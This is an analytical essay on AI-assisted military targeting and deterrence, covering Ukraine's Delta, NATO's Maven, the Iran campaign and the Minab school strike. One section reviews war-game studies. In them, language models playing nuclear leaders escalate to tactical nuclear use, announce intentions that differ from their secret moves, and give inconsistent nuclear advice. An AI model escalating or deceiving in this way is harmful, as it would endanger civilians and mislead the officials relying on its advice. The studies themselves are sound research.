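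So the fourth premise holds better for whole systems than for single inventions. An army needs years to build a shared map and get its soldiers to use it, and a rival that starts late still needs most of those years. But Ukraine's lead in such software was probably widest from 2023 to 2025, when its southern offensive failed and Russia went on to take hundreds of square kilometres a month. Russia's advance nearly stopped in 2026, as Svod was spreading through its army. Ukraine might have lost much more ground without Delta, but a lead of about three years did not let it regain the initiative.

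## Deterrence

Russia noticed Ukraine's lead in shared maps and labelled drone footage, since it later built a similar map and archive. But the fifth premise requires a rival to give up something it would otherwise have done, and a government can copy a tool without fearing it.

Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from acting by changing what it expects to happen. Deterrence by denial convinces the opponent that an attack would fail, and deterrence by punishment convinces it that the losses would exceed any gain. For example, a government might value a border district at 10, expect an attack to bring losses of 3, and give itself an even chance of success. Its expected net gain is 10 × 0.5 − 3 = 2, so it attacks. Either cutting the chance of success to 20% through denial or raising the losses to 6 through punishment would reduce the expected net gain to −1. A government that is 90% sure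 of success would still expect a net gain of 3 despite the punishment.

Both kinds of deterrence need a capability, the will to use it, and an opponent who believes in both. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls that Henry Kissinger, the former US national security adviser, described deterrence as these three things multiplied together. If any of them is zero, there is no deterrence, so even an excellent targeting program cannot deter Moscow if Moscow doesn't know about it.

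### A watched border

NATO is relying partly on the Maven Smart System for deterrence by denial. The alliance's communications agency, NCIA, finished buying its own version on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Eight people working under two US Army officers introduced it, according to AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. By March 2026 it was running at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium and at another headquarters in the Dutch town of Brunssum. A headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, expected it in April or May. Vice Admiral James Morley, the deputy commander in Norfolk, told Janes that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

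On 22 June Maven reached what NATO (2026) calls "full technical operational capability", and the alliance's security board cleared it for the classified network. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) leaves out "technical", which makes the milestone sound bigger. The software meets the command's requirements, but NATO still has to extend it to all the headquarters below the top level. Poland signed a contract for Maven in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). A headquarters with Maven still needs drones, shells and crews near the border to stop a column.

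According to The Times, as retold by 24 Канал, the system is meant to show allied forces along the whole eastern flank and raise an alarm if, for example, Russia moves elite airborne troops towards the Baltic states. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business and has a commercial interest in the system, said that in a war NATO would use Palantir to plan its operations and strike targets. France and Germany have worried about depending on the system, while Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands supported its adoption.

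Other plans for the eastern flank add weapons and obstacles. In July 2025 General Christopher Donahue, commander of the US Army in Europe, announced an "Eastern Flank Deterrence Line" that would start in the Baltic states, with shared data and common launchers. Poland and the three Baltic states had announced border fortifications the year before.

The case for a watched border is based on a scenario in which Russia seizes a border town within hours, before the allies can agree on a response, and then threatens to escalate if they try to take it back. Surveillance would reveal the troops while they gathered, and fast targeting would let the allies hit them as they crossed. The attackers would arrive too weak to hold the town, so the allies would not have to choose between accepting the loss and launching a large counterattack.

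Early warning helps only if governments act on it in time. Maven can shorten the time it takes to notice a threat, but not the time 32 allies take to agree. Suppose Russia needs ten days to assemble its force and allied reinforcements need seven days to arrive. If software raises the alarm on day two and governments decide within a day, the reinforcements arrive on day ten, just in time. If governments take four days to decide, the reinforcements arrive on day thirteen, three days too late.

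The invasion of Ukraine shows that surveillance alone does not always deter an attack. The United States published satellite pictures and intelligence about the Russian build-up for months beforehand. Russia attacked anyway, apparently because its leaders expected Kyiv to fall within days. They underestimated both Ukraine's capability and its will to fight.

A bigger objection is that Russia has kept attacking for years across a very closely watched front. Its commanders know what drones do to assault groups, yet Russia still took very heavy casualties in November for almost no new ground. Denial has worked on the battlefield, where most of the attacks fail, but it has not persuaded Moscow to stop them.

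Stopping a war is harder than not starting one, however. Russia has declared four Ukrainian regions its own, and Putin would have to justify a retreat to a country that has already lost many soldiers fighting for them. He has made no such commitment in Estonia. Russia's persistence in the Donbas therefore shows that heavy losses alone do not change its aims, but it is weaker evidence about whether Russia would start a second war. Its restraint towards NATO territory is also hard to attribute to software, because Russia had not invaded a NATO member before Maven or the drone kill zone existed, and American nuclear weapons protect the alliance.

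### Strikes on a nuclear-armed state

Ukraine had no comparable threat of punishment in 2022. It built one during the war and now sends hundreds of long-range drones into Russia on many days. Ukrainian officers plan some of the routes with Palantir's PRISMA. Ukraine uses these strikes more to make Russia stop its invasion, which strategists call compellence, than to deter new actions. The strikes have sharply cut Russian fuel production but have not visibly changed Moscow's demands.

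Russia has tried to use nuclear threats to limit such strikes and the Western help behind them. Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert three days after the invasion, and in September 2022 he said his threat to use every available means was not a bluff. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, also points to Russia's false claim that Ukraine was building a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material.

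In 2024 Russia lowered its published threshold for nuclear use. The 2020 version of its doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the existence of the state was in danger. The version Putin signed on 19 November 2024 requires only a critical threat to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, and adds a large launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across Russia's border to the list of conditions.

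The timing suggested that the doctrine was aimed at Washington, which had just allowed Ukraine to fire American ATACMS missiles into Russia. Two days after the signing, Russia hit Dnipro with a new missile, the Oreshnik, which can carry nuclear warheads but carried none that time. On many nights in 2026, Ukraine's raids have arguably met the doctrine's condition on drones. Russia has answered them with conventional attacks on Ukrainian cities. The doctrine permits the use of nuclear weapons in such cases but does not require it, and each raid that draws no nuclear response makes the new wording less frightening.

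Russian threats did restrain the United States for a time. Fear of escalation was one reason Washington took so long to let Ukraine fire ATACMS into Russia. In his investigation of the Wiesbaden partnership, Entous reported that in the autumn of 2022 American agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50% if Russia's lines in the south collapsed, compared with an earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. If the 50% estimate was right, a faster Ukrainian advance would have made nuclear use more likely, so the risk of escalation may limit the use of better targeting most when it is most effective.

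Ukraine has been less restrained. As Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out, it has hit targets directly connected with Russia's nuclear forces, including bomber bases that it attacked on 1 June 2025 with drones hidden in lorries. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon or openly bombed the supply hubs in Poland. Nuclear threats have limited the weapons that outside powers supply and their direct involvement, but they have not protected Russian territory from a non-nuclear neighbour.

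Drone warfare in Ukraine may also have made tactical nuclear weapons less useful in battle. Victor Taran argues in the Ukrainian outlet Obozrevatel, translated in War on the Rocks' *The Divine Calculus of the Ukraine War's End* (2026), that these weapons were meant to break dense defences, whereas Ukraine's are thin and its kill zone is 20 kilometres deep. If one warhead destroyed every drone crew within two kilometres, it would clear 12.6 square kilometres, so a corridor ten kilometres wide through that zone would take about 16 warheads. Assault troops would then have to cross contaminated ground. Taran calls Russia's nuclear threats blackmail. However, his argument covers only military usefulness, and a government could still use one weapon to frighten its enemies into negotiating.

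Nothing in the record suggests that Moscow treats a strike planned with AI as worse than any other. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), an Atlantic Council study, similarly concludes that using military AI does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, and that the target, the damage and the casualties matter more. At a closed workshop, experts ranked possible responses to an imagined attack by a mass of AI-guided drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, then conventional strikes, and considered it politically unacceptable to disable the drones' electronics with a nuclear blast. These were Western experts, and Russian generals may choose differently.

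### Showing what software can do

An army can parade its tanks but not a recognition model, and revealing how the model works may help the enemy defeat it. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long have studied this problem with Cold War cases. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and Washington kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their boats quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets did so, and the Americans needed years to recover part of their advantage. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) argues that a state must reveal a capability for it to deter, but that the capability may stop working once revealed.

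In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long conclude from such cases that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if they doubt that the opponent can counter it. By these criteria, states would be more likely to reveal some kinds of software used in Ukraine than others.

| What an army could reveal | How fast an opponent could counter it | Better to |
|---|---|---|
| That every unit shares one map | Slowly, by attacking links and devices | Reveal |
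| Which disguises a recognition model misses | Within days, with paint, nets or dummies | Conceal |
| Which routes a planning program prefers | Within days, by moving air defences | Conceal |
| How many drones and trained crews it has | Over months, by building more defences | Reveal |

Green and Long add a third option, revealing a weapon's effect while misleading the enemy about how it works. They think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. Combat produces a similar result without deception. Russian staff officers know how quickly shells arrive after a gun fires and which refineries burned, but not whether a model, a map or a drone pilot made the difference. Ukraine also advertises its capabilities. In May it let CNN film the PRISMA control room, and its ministers announce totals of destroyed targets.

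The war has therefore done a lot to convince Russia that Ukraine can find and hit its troops, but much less to show what NATO can do with similar software. Holmes points out that secret weapons tend to disappoint because their users cannot practise with them realistically, but exercises can reveal weakness. A Russian planner could read the Ukrainian team's success at Hedgehog, the exercise in Estonia, as proof that the software works or that NATO's battalions are easy targets.

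Petrov (2026), in *НАТО будет использовать Maven для отслеживания передвижения российских войск*, told readers of the Russian state news site Вести that Maven would track Russian troops and pick out targets. This shows that Moscow has heard of the system, but not that it believes the system performs well. Kunertova advises NATO to "deter by ambiguity", keeping sensitive AI systems too opaque for opponents to understand. This protects the models, but opponents who cannot see how a system works may also assume that it has little capability. Publicising the measured results of exercises while hiding the methods would give them more reason to believe in it.

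### Submarines and mobile missiles

The most serious claim about AI and deterrence is that AI could undermine nuclear retaliation. Since the late 1950s the nuclear powers have relied on being able to strike back after a surprise attack, and they hide some of their weapons on submarines and lorries. If AI could find all of these at once, one side might destroy the other's arsenal before it could respond. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) warns that a lead in AI could upset the nuclear balance in this way. A state able to carry out such an attack might coerce others with the threat alone.

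Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani responded to this fear in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 article in Foreign Affairs, and discussed it on the podcast 80,000 Hours. They consider three ways AI might undermine deterrence: locating the hidden weapons, disabling the networks that control them, and greatly improving missile defences. They expect deterrence to survive, mainly because an attacker would need near-perfect success against everything at once, with no chance to rehearse. To see how demanding that is, suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker destroys each one independently with the same probability.

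| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Destroying 95% of an enemy's guns would be a major military success, but a president who expected to destroy 95% of an enemy's nuclear missiles would still be risking several cities. Complete success becomes more likely if the misses are linked. For example, if one flaw in the enemy's radio procedures exposes every launcher, the attacker finds either nearly all of them or nearly none. The attacker still has to be sure beforehand which of the two it will be.

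Ukraine's experience offers little help to anyone planning an attack on hidden nuclear forces. Drones find howitzers in Ukraine because thousands of drones fly over a narrow strip of land every day. Nobody can cover the forests of Siberia with cheap drones in the same way, and cameras cannot see submarines deep underwater. The bombers that Ukraine hit in June 2025 were parked on known airfields, where anyone with satellite pictures could find them. The raid is good evidence that cheap drones threaten nuclear forces in plain view, but it provides almost no evidence about the threat to hidden ones.

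AI could also help states hide their forces. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts the fear of a disarming strike with the view of Edward Geist, who expects AI to improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine". The Cold War gives some reason for optimism. After the West became better at hunting submarines, Soviet missile boats stayed in protected waters close to home, where they could still threaten American cities.

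Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry that AI could spur arms races, riskier postures and dangerously short response times even if deterrence holds, according to Rodriguez, who interviewed them. A government that wrongly believes an opponent's AI can expose its missiles may build more of them, or plan to launch them on the first warning.

### Fast decisions and false alarms

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, argue that Petrov could overrule the machine because he knew how it worked. An official who receives a confident estimate from a model that nobody can explain is less able to judge whether to overrule it.

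Petrov's judgment also made statistical sense, for the same reason that most software alerts over quiet fields are false. If the chance of an American attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000 and the system raised a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000, only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

Nazir and Imtiaz support a rule they call "default-to-delay", under which unusual data would make a nuclear warning system slow down and require confirmation. Kunertova recommends that NATO agree on thresholds in advance and let commanders act without asking when time is short. The two recommendations are compatible if they apply to different decisions. Commanders can safely have standing permission to shoot down drones, but a nuclear alert needs to be checked for as long as the missiles' flight time allows.

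Johnson makes a more general argument, which he calls mostly deductive because so little evidence exists. AI tools give commanders a better view of the battlefield, but they also speed up the fighting and leave leaders less time to think and to read an opponent's signals. He builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which each side frightens the other by letting a crisis become harder to control. If machines add to the element of chance, two governments may end up in a war that neither chose. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* raises a related concern, that commanders under pressure may receive a list of possible responses that leaves out the more imaginative ones.

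In the war in Ukraine, faster targeting has not so far led to faster political decisions. Gunners decide within minutes, while Washington argued for months over whether Ukraine could fire ATACMS into Russia. When about twenty Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, allied aircraft shot some down and Warsaw asked for formal consultations, a response close to the one experts at Kunertova's workshop preferred. But neither Moscow nor Washington feared losing its nuclear forces in these cases, so they are only a mild test of Johnson's argument.

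### Language models in simulated crises

Because planning assistants such as SPECTR and Marichka may soon suggest courses of action, researchers have begun to test how language models behave in a crisis. No government is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will keep control. But a model's advice could still shape what those people consider.

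Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention, and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. With a small probability, the program replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the player affected knew it was an accident.

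At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Players sometimes reduced the violence but never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely deterred opponents, who stepped back only 25% of the time. Three players reached all-out nuclear war, two of them because of the game's accident rule. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, because it became willing to escalate as time ran out.

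These games cannot predict what a real government would do with such a model. The states were fictional, the rules rewarded winning territory, and some prompts told the players that their opportunity might not return. Each pairing played only six games. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, which could partly explain the change in GPT-5.2. Nazir and Imtiaz overstate the findings when they write that this research "proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo", the norm against using nuclear weapons.

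*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, found more restraint. It gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios with real countries in the leading role and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22%, depending on the model. The researchers come from CSIS and Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, but they published the scenarios and answers so that others can check them.

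The two results can both be right, because a single multiple-choice question does not let a conflict build up over twenty turns. For a staff officer, the larger study's most useful finding is that the models often answered inconsistently. The team asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. An officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be the opposite. The team had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether experts would be more consistent.

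Small changes to a prompt can affect a model's advice on nuclear use as much as the choice of model. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival without retaliation. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. With the English prompt, telling it to reason in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese gave 37%. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language. The prompt presented the scenario as an academic game, and launching was the winning move by design, so the launch rates are weak evidence of what models would recommend in real crises, but the size of the swings is worrying.

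A model's advice also depends on the forecasts it is given. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked an older model, GPT-4o mini, whether to invade in five imagined crises. One closely resembled Russia's position in early 2022, with 190,000 troops massed on a neighbour's border. Changing the stated chance of victory from at most 30% to at least 70% raised the model's score for invading by about 25 points out of 100, and high support at home added about as much. Russia's leaders badly overestimated their chances in February 2022, and a model given the same optimistic forecast would probably have encouraged them.

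All of these tests used models that developers have since replaced, and none used a military system with its own data and instructions. Armies are nevertheless putting language models close to such decisions. NATO's version of Maven can run models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, and during the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026 it automated the responses of the opposing force. If the simulated enemy escalates as readily as the models in Payne's games, officers may learn to expect escalation from a real enemy. NATO could check for this by repeating the exercise with different models and comparing how often the enemy resorts to nuclear weapons.

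## What it means for states that have these systems and states that do not

Few states fit neatly into the "have, have-not world" that a speaker at a Palantir event described in the spring of 2026. The speaker also said that a system that cuts the targeting cycle from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete (Al-Monitor, 2026). NATO hopes that Maven will help to deter Russia, but an American company owns the software, and much of the intelligence that makes it useful comes from Washington. Ukraine writes good software but needs foreign satellites. Most of its allies can buy Maven but can't keep it running if the supplier withdraws.

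### Maven over Iran

The United States comes closest to having all of these systems. On 28 February 2026 it began Operation Epic Fury, an air and missile campaign against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that, according to senior officials, Maven helped them pick the most important targets and the weapons to use. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

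American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours over Iran, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. Other comparisons make the gain look smaller. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, notes that the 1991 Gulf War opened with strikes on 150 targets, and that the US military said it used roughly twice the firepower on the first day over Iran as on the first day of the 2003 Iraq war.

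A more revealing comparison is the campaign in Yemen the year before, when the United States struck just over 1,000 Houthi targets in 52 days, or fewer than 20 a day. US Central Command, which is responsible for both countries, was already using Maven in 2024, yet it hit 17 or 18 times as many targets a day in Iran. Maven had improved in the meantime, and Iran offered far more targets. But Washington also chose to commit many more aircraft and missiles, which the software doesn't explain.

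The ability to find targets does not seem to have limited American strikes in Iran. According to a Washington Post report cited by the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, Maven could process 5,000 targets a day once it included language models, up from fewer than 100 before the military used any AI for the job. If so, it could process about 15 targets for every one that American forces struck. An army with only enough munitions for 50 strikes a day would gain little from that capacity.

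After three weeks of the air campaign against Iran, the Americans were mostly using cheaper, short-range munitions, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Aircraft have to fly close to the target to drop them, which is safe only where air defences are weak. Neither side in Ukraine can do this over the other's territory. Many of Iran's military sites were also buildings whose positions were already recorded, while Ukrainian and Russian crews hide and move. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

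Iran, which had no such system, was not obsolete after three weeks. CSIS found that its drone and missile launches fell sharply after four days but continued at a low level. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley doubts American supply chains could support the same pace for months or years. He wants to prepare for fights of 90 to 180 days. The war in Ukraine has lasted more than four and a half years.

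### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026) also counts at least 157 dead, and 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

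American records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Maven then included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day. Maven draws on more than 150 sources, and some Central Command staff expected it to detect outdated records by itself, according to Bloomberg reporting retold by the Ukrainian magazine Фокус.

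Palantir responds that it is not responsible for the source data and that nothing shows its software caused the strike. Sources who spoke to Semafor also blamed people rather than AI. Their argument is reasonable, since planners working from paper lists could have made the same mistake with the same record. CNN's sources said officials had ignored repeated warnings that the intelligence was years old, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

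Still, faster software makes old errors more dangerous if checking does not speed up too. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that one person did the work on a thousand targets in two weeks, whereas in 2003 it took 50 to 100 analysts six months, according to Rudaw. With twelve-hour days, that leaves about ten minutes per target. If a proper check for civilians took an hour, a thousand targets would keep one checker busy for 100 ten-hour days, or a team of ten for ten days. Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, Фокус reports, and nobody from that team examined the school.

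The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by 23 October. The account above therefore relies on anonymous insiders, who may want to shift blame from their own offices. The best-supported part of the account is that the record was outdated, on which several news organisations agree. It is less certain how much the staff deferred to Maven.

### What Washington can withhold

A supplier's leverage depends on how soon a cut-off would hurt the recipient and how long the recipient would need to find a substitute. Ukraine's dependence on the United States varies widely by item.

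| What Ukraine gets | Who can stop it | Effect of an interruption | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite links | SpaceX | Recorded hits on Russian equipment fell 71% on the first day of the October 2026 speed limits | Radio and cable, at shorter range |
| Coordinates and warnings from satellites and aircraft | US government | Weaker long-range rocket strikes within days in March 2025 | Its own drones, mostly near the front |
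| Software that combines data | Palantir | No interruption reported | Delta, and later perhaps SPECTR and Marichka |

Washington ended its March 2025 pause in intelligence sharing on the day Kyiv accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Russia, which did not depend on American intelligence, did not accept the proposal. The United States could thus put pressure on its partner much more easily than on Russia.

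Software can also control access in less visible ways. CSIS describes a feature of Maven that tracks American rules on sharing intelligence with foreigners, handles requests and sends approved material to partners automatically. This should help allies, who often wait a long time for clearance. But two armies with the same program may see different maps, and the one with fewer permissions may not know what is missing.

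Each time a supplier uses its leverage, it gives the dependent state a reason to look for alternatives. Ukraine can replace Palantir's software more easily than SpaceX's satellites, because programmers need only computers and data to write software, while a satellite network requires rockets and thousands of spacecraft.

### Ukraine's cards

At least 18 American technology companies were directly supporting Ukraine's war effort or civilian needs by February 2024, according to *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues, 2025). Several sold satellite pictures, and others analysed intelligence. Volunteers started Delta years before the invasion, so Bienvenue and colleagues are wrong to say Ukraine developed it as the war went on. But their view that Delta is partly an attempt to keep control in Ukrainian hands does fit the government's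 decisions to spread it through the armed forces.

Ukraine has less money and fewer weapons to offer than its partners, but it has combat footage they can't get elsewhere. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the newly appointed defence minister, called this data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*. In February 2025 President Trump had told Zelensky that he did not have the cards. Ukraine opened the data to allies on 12 March 2026 (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026).

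Steckler and Winter-Levy argue in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (2026) that Kyiv is turning the data into strategic leverage and that other countries should take note. Sharing the data gives allies a reason to keep working with Ukraine after the fighting ends, but it is weak leverage in a crisis. If Ukraine stopped sharing footage, a partner's models would get worse over months as Russian equipment changed, whereas Ukraine would notice the same week if Washington stopped sharing intelligence.

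An American company already holds Ukrainian footage, which also reduces what Kyiv can charge for more. The United States now has records of 13,000 of its own strikes, but they are a poor substitute because they show little of what happens under heavy jamming against crews who hide. Ukraine's experience may give it more bargaining power than its footage, since an ally can copy footage quickly but needs Ukrainian instructors to learn how a drone crew and a gun battery work together.

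### Europe argues over control

Reuters reported in November 2026 that European defence ministries are trying to limit their dependence on Palantir (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*). Some officials admit that Europe has no exact equivalent to Palantir in scale or operational experience, according to The Jerusalem Post (*European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*).

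Germany has made the most specific objection. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who leads the military's cyber service, said in April that his forces wanted such functions for their own database but could not give a company's staff access to it (Reuters' *Germany's military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt*). Palantir's staff in Kyiv adapt its tools to what soldiers need, which will be harder for engineers who can't see the data. A ministry that keeps outsiders out can either accept slower improvement or hire enough programmers of its own.

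In July President Macron and Chancellor Merz signed a declaration on a sovereign European digital system for defence, with the French program Arcadia as its starting point, according to Stanciuc's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (2026). By September, German officials were worrying in internal notes that Arcadia would replace an American dependency with a French one, according to a Politico report cited in Stanciuc's *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (2026). The same article says Brussels had refused to fund Arcadia as a project of common interest. Meanwhile, the German army was comparing offers from 30 companies and planned to introduce its chosen system in 2027, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026).

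Several systems will probably operate side by side, since NATO and Poland have chosen Maven. If every pair of systems needs its own connection, three systems need three connections and six need fifteen. With a common data standard, each system would need only one connection, but the allies would have to agree on the standard. Until they do, national control could force staff to retype data from one system into another again, which Maven and Delta were supposed to end.

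*Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reported on 1 December that Alex Karp had accused European officials of recklessness for turning away from American technology. Karp sells that technology, but the risk he describes is real if Europe gives up a working system years before it has another. Delta offers Germany a middle course because Ukraine plans to share the source code, and an army that has the code can keep running the program even if Kyiv later withdraws its support.

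### Companies that choose their customers

Bienvenue and colleagues argue that Palantir and similar companies differ from older arms makers because they keep control of the systems after selling them. A government can drive a tank it has bought without asking the manufacturer, but it needs a company's cooperation every day to use that company's satellite network or hosted software. They conclude that some authority over war is moving from states to companies, whose first duty is to their investors.

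This year's dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic supports part of that. Claude was the only advanced language model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Maven used it. When Anthropic refused to drop the safeguards in its contract, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. American forces still used the model in Iran because no replacement was ready. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply classified networks. In September, officials expected to finish moving classified work away from Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

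One company could refuse the most powerful customer in the world, but only for the months the customer needed to replace it. SpaceX is in a stronger position because no rival has a comparable network. Its block on Russian terminals in February changed the fighting within days, though it acted with the Ukrainian government. SpaceX's role in the October limits on Ukrainian drones is less clear, because the company denies imposing any.

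Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department would never again depend on a single AI model. Yet the department is tying itself more closely to a single company for Maven, the program around the model. It is making Maven a permanent budget item and requested $2.3 billion for it and a related system for the 2027 financial year, CSIS reports.

### China and Russia

China supplies both sides. If Kasapoğlu is right that nearly all unmanned systems in the war depend on Chinese parts or materials, China could slow drone production in Ukraine or Russia more effectively than many battlefield countermeasures do.

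In 2023 Reuters reviewed almost 100 articles in Chinese defence journals and found researchers drawing lessons from the war in Ukraine. They wanted the means to shoot down Starlink satellites and to protect tanks from shoulder-fired missiles. The articles do not show what China's leaders have decided or what its army can do.

Some Chinese plans that look like lessons from Ukraine are older than the invasion. China wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and it filed plans for its own large satellite network in 2020. According to the Pentagon, a Chinese concept called multi-domain precision warfare dates to 2021. It relies on AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in an opponent's military network. The war may have made these plans more urgent.

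Claims about what the war means for Taiwan are speculation. One could argue that it should discourage Beijing from invading, because the strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest and a landing ship travelling at 30 kilometres an hour would be in plain view for more than four hours. One could also argue the opposite, because Ukraine's allies can send drones and shells by road from Poland, while China could try to cut Taiwan off. China can also make far more drones than Russia.

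Russia has shown that a state can build usable command software without access to the leading suppliers, though a few years late. Its weakness is its dependence on hardware and communications links that others control, as the loss of Starlink showed, and it also needs Chinese parts. Russia can probably keep its command software working whatever Washington does, but that would be less certain if Beijing changed its policy.

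### What a licence does not include

Many soldiers and scholars think organisation and training matter more than who owns the software. The Minab strike supports this view, since the United States had the best tools and still lacked a working link between an analyst's note and a database. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. According to CSIS, congressional auditors found in 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide CJADC2, its plan to connect all sensors and weapons, and made poor use of lessons from its own experiments.

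Ukraine's experience supports the same view. Its volunteers built Delta with little money, and ten Ukrainian specialists were skilled enough to knock out two battalions in an exercise in Estonia. But training can't replace a missing satellite link, as the October speed limits showed. How much a state gains from a system depends on how well it is organised to use it, but the system's owner decides whether it keeps running in a crisis.

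A small state can't build its own Starlink or Maven, but it can keep its target records current, let junior commanders approve strikes, and plant false targets in exercises to test whether its officers notice them. An army that buys a licence for such a system without doing this work will mainly make the same mistakes faster.
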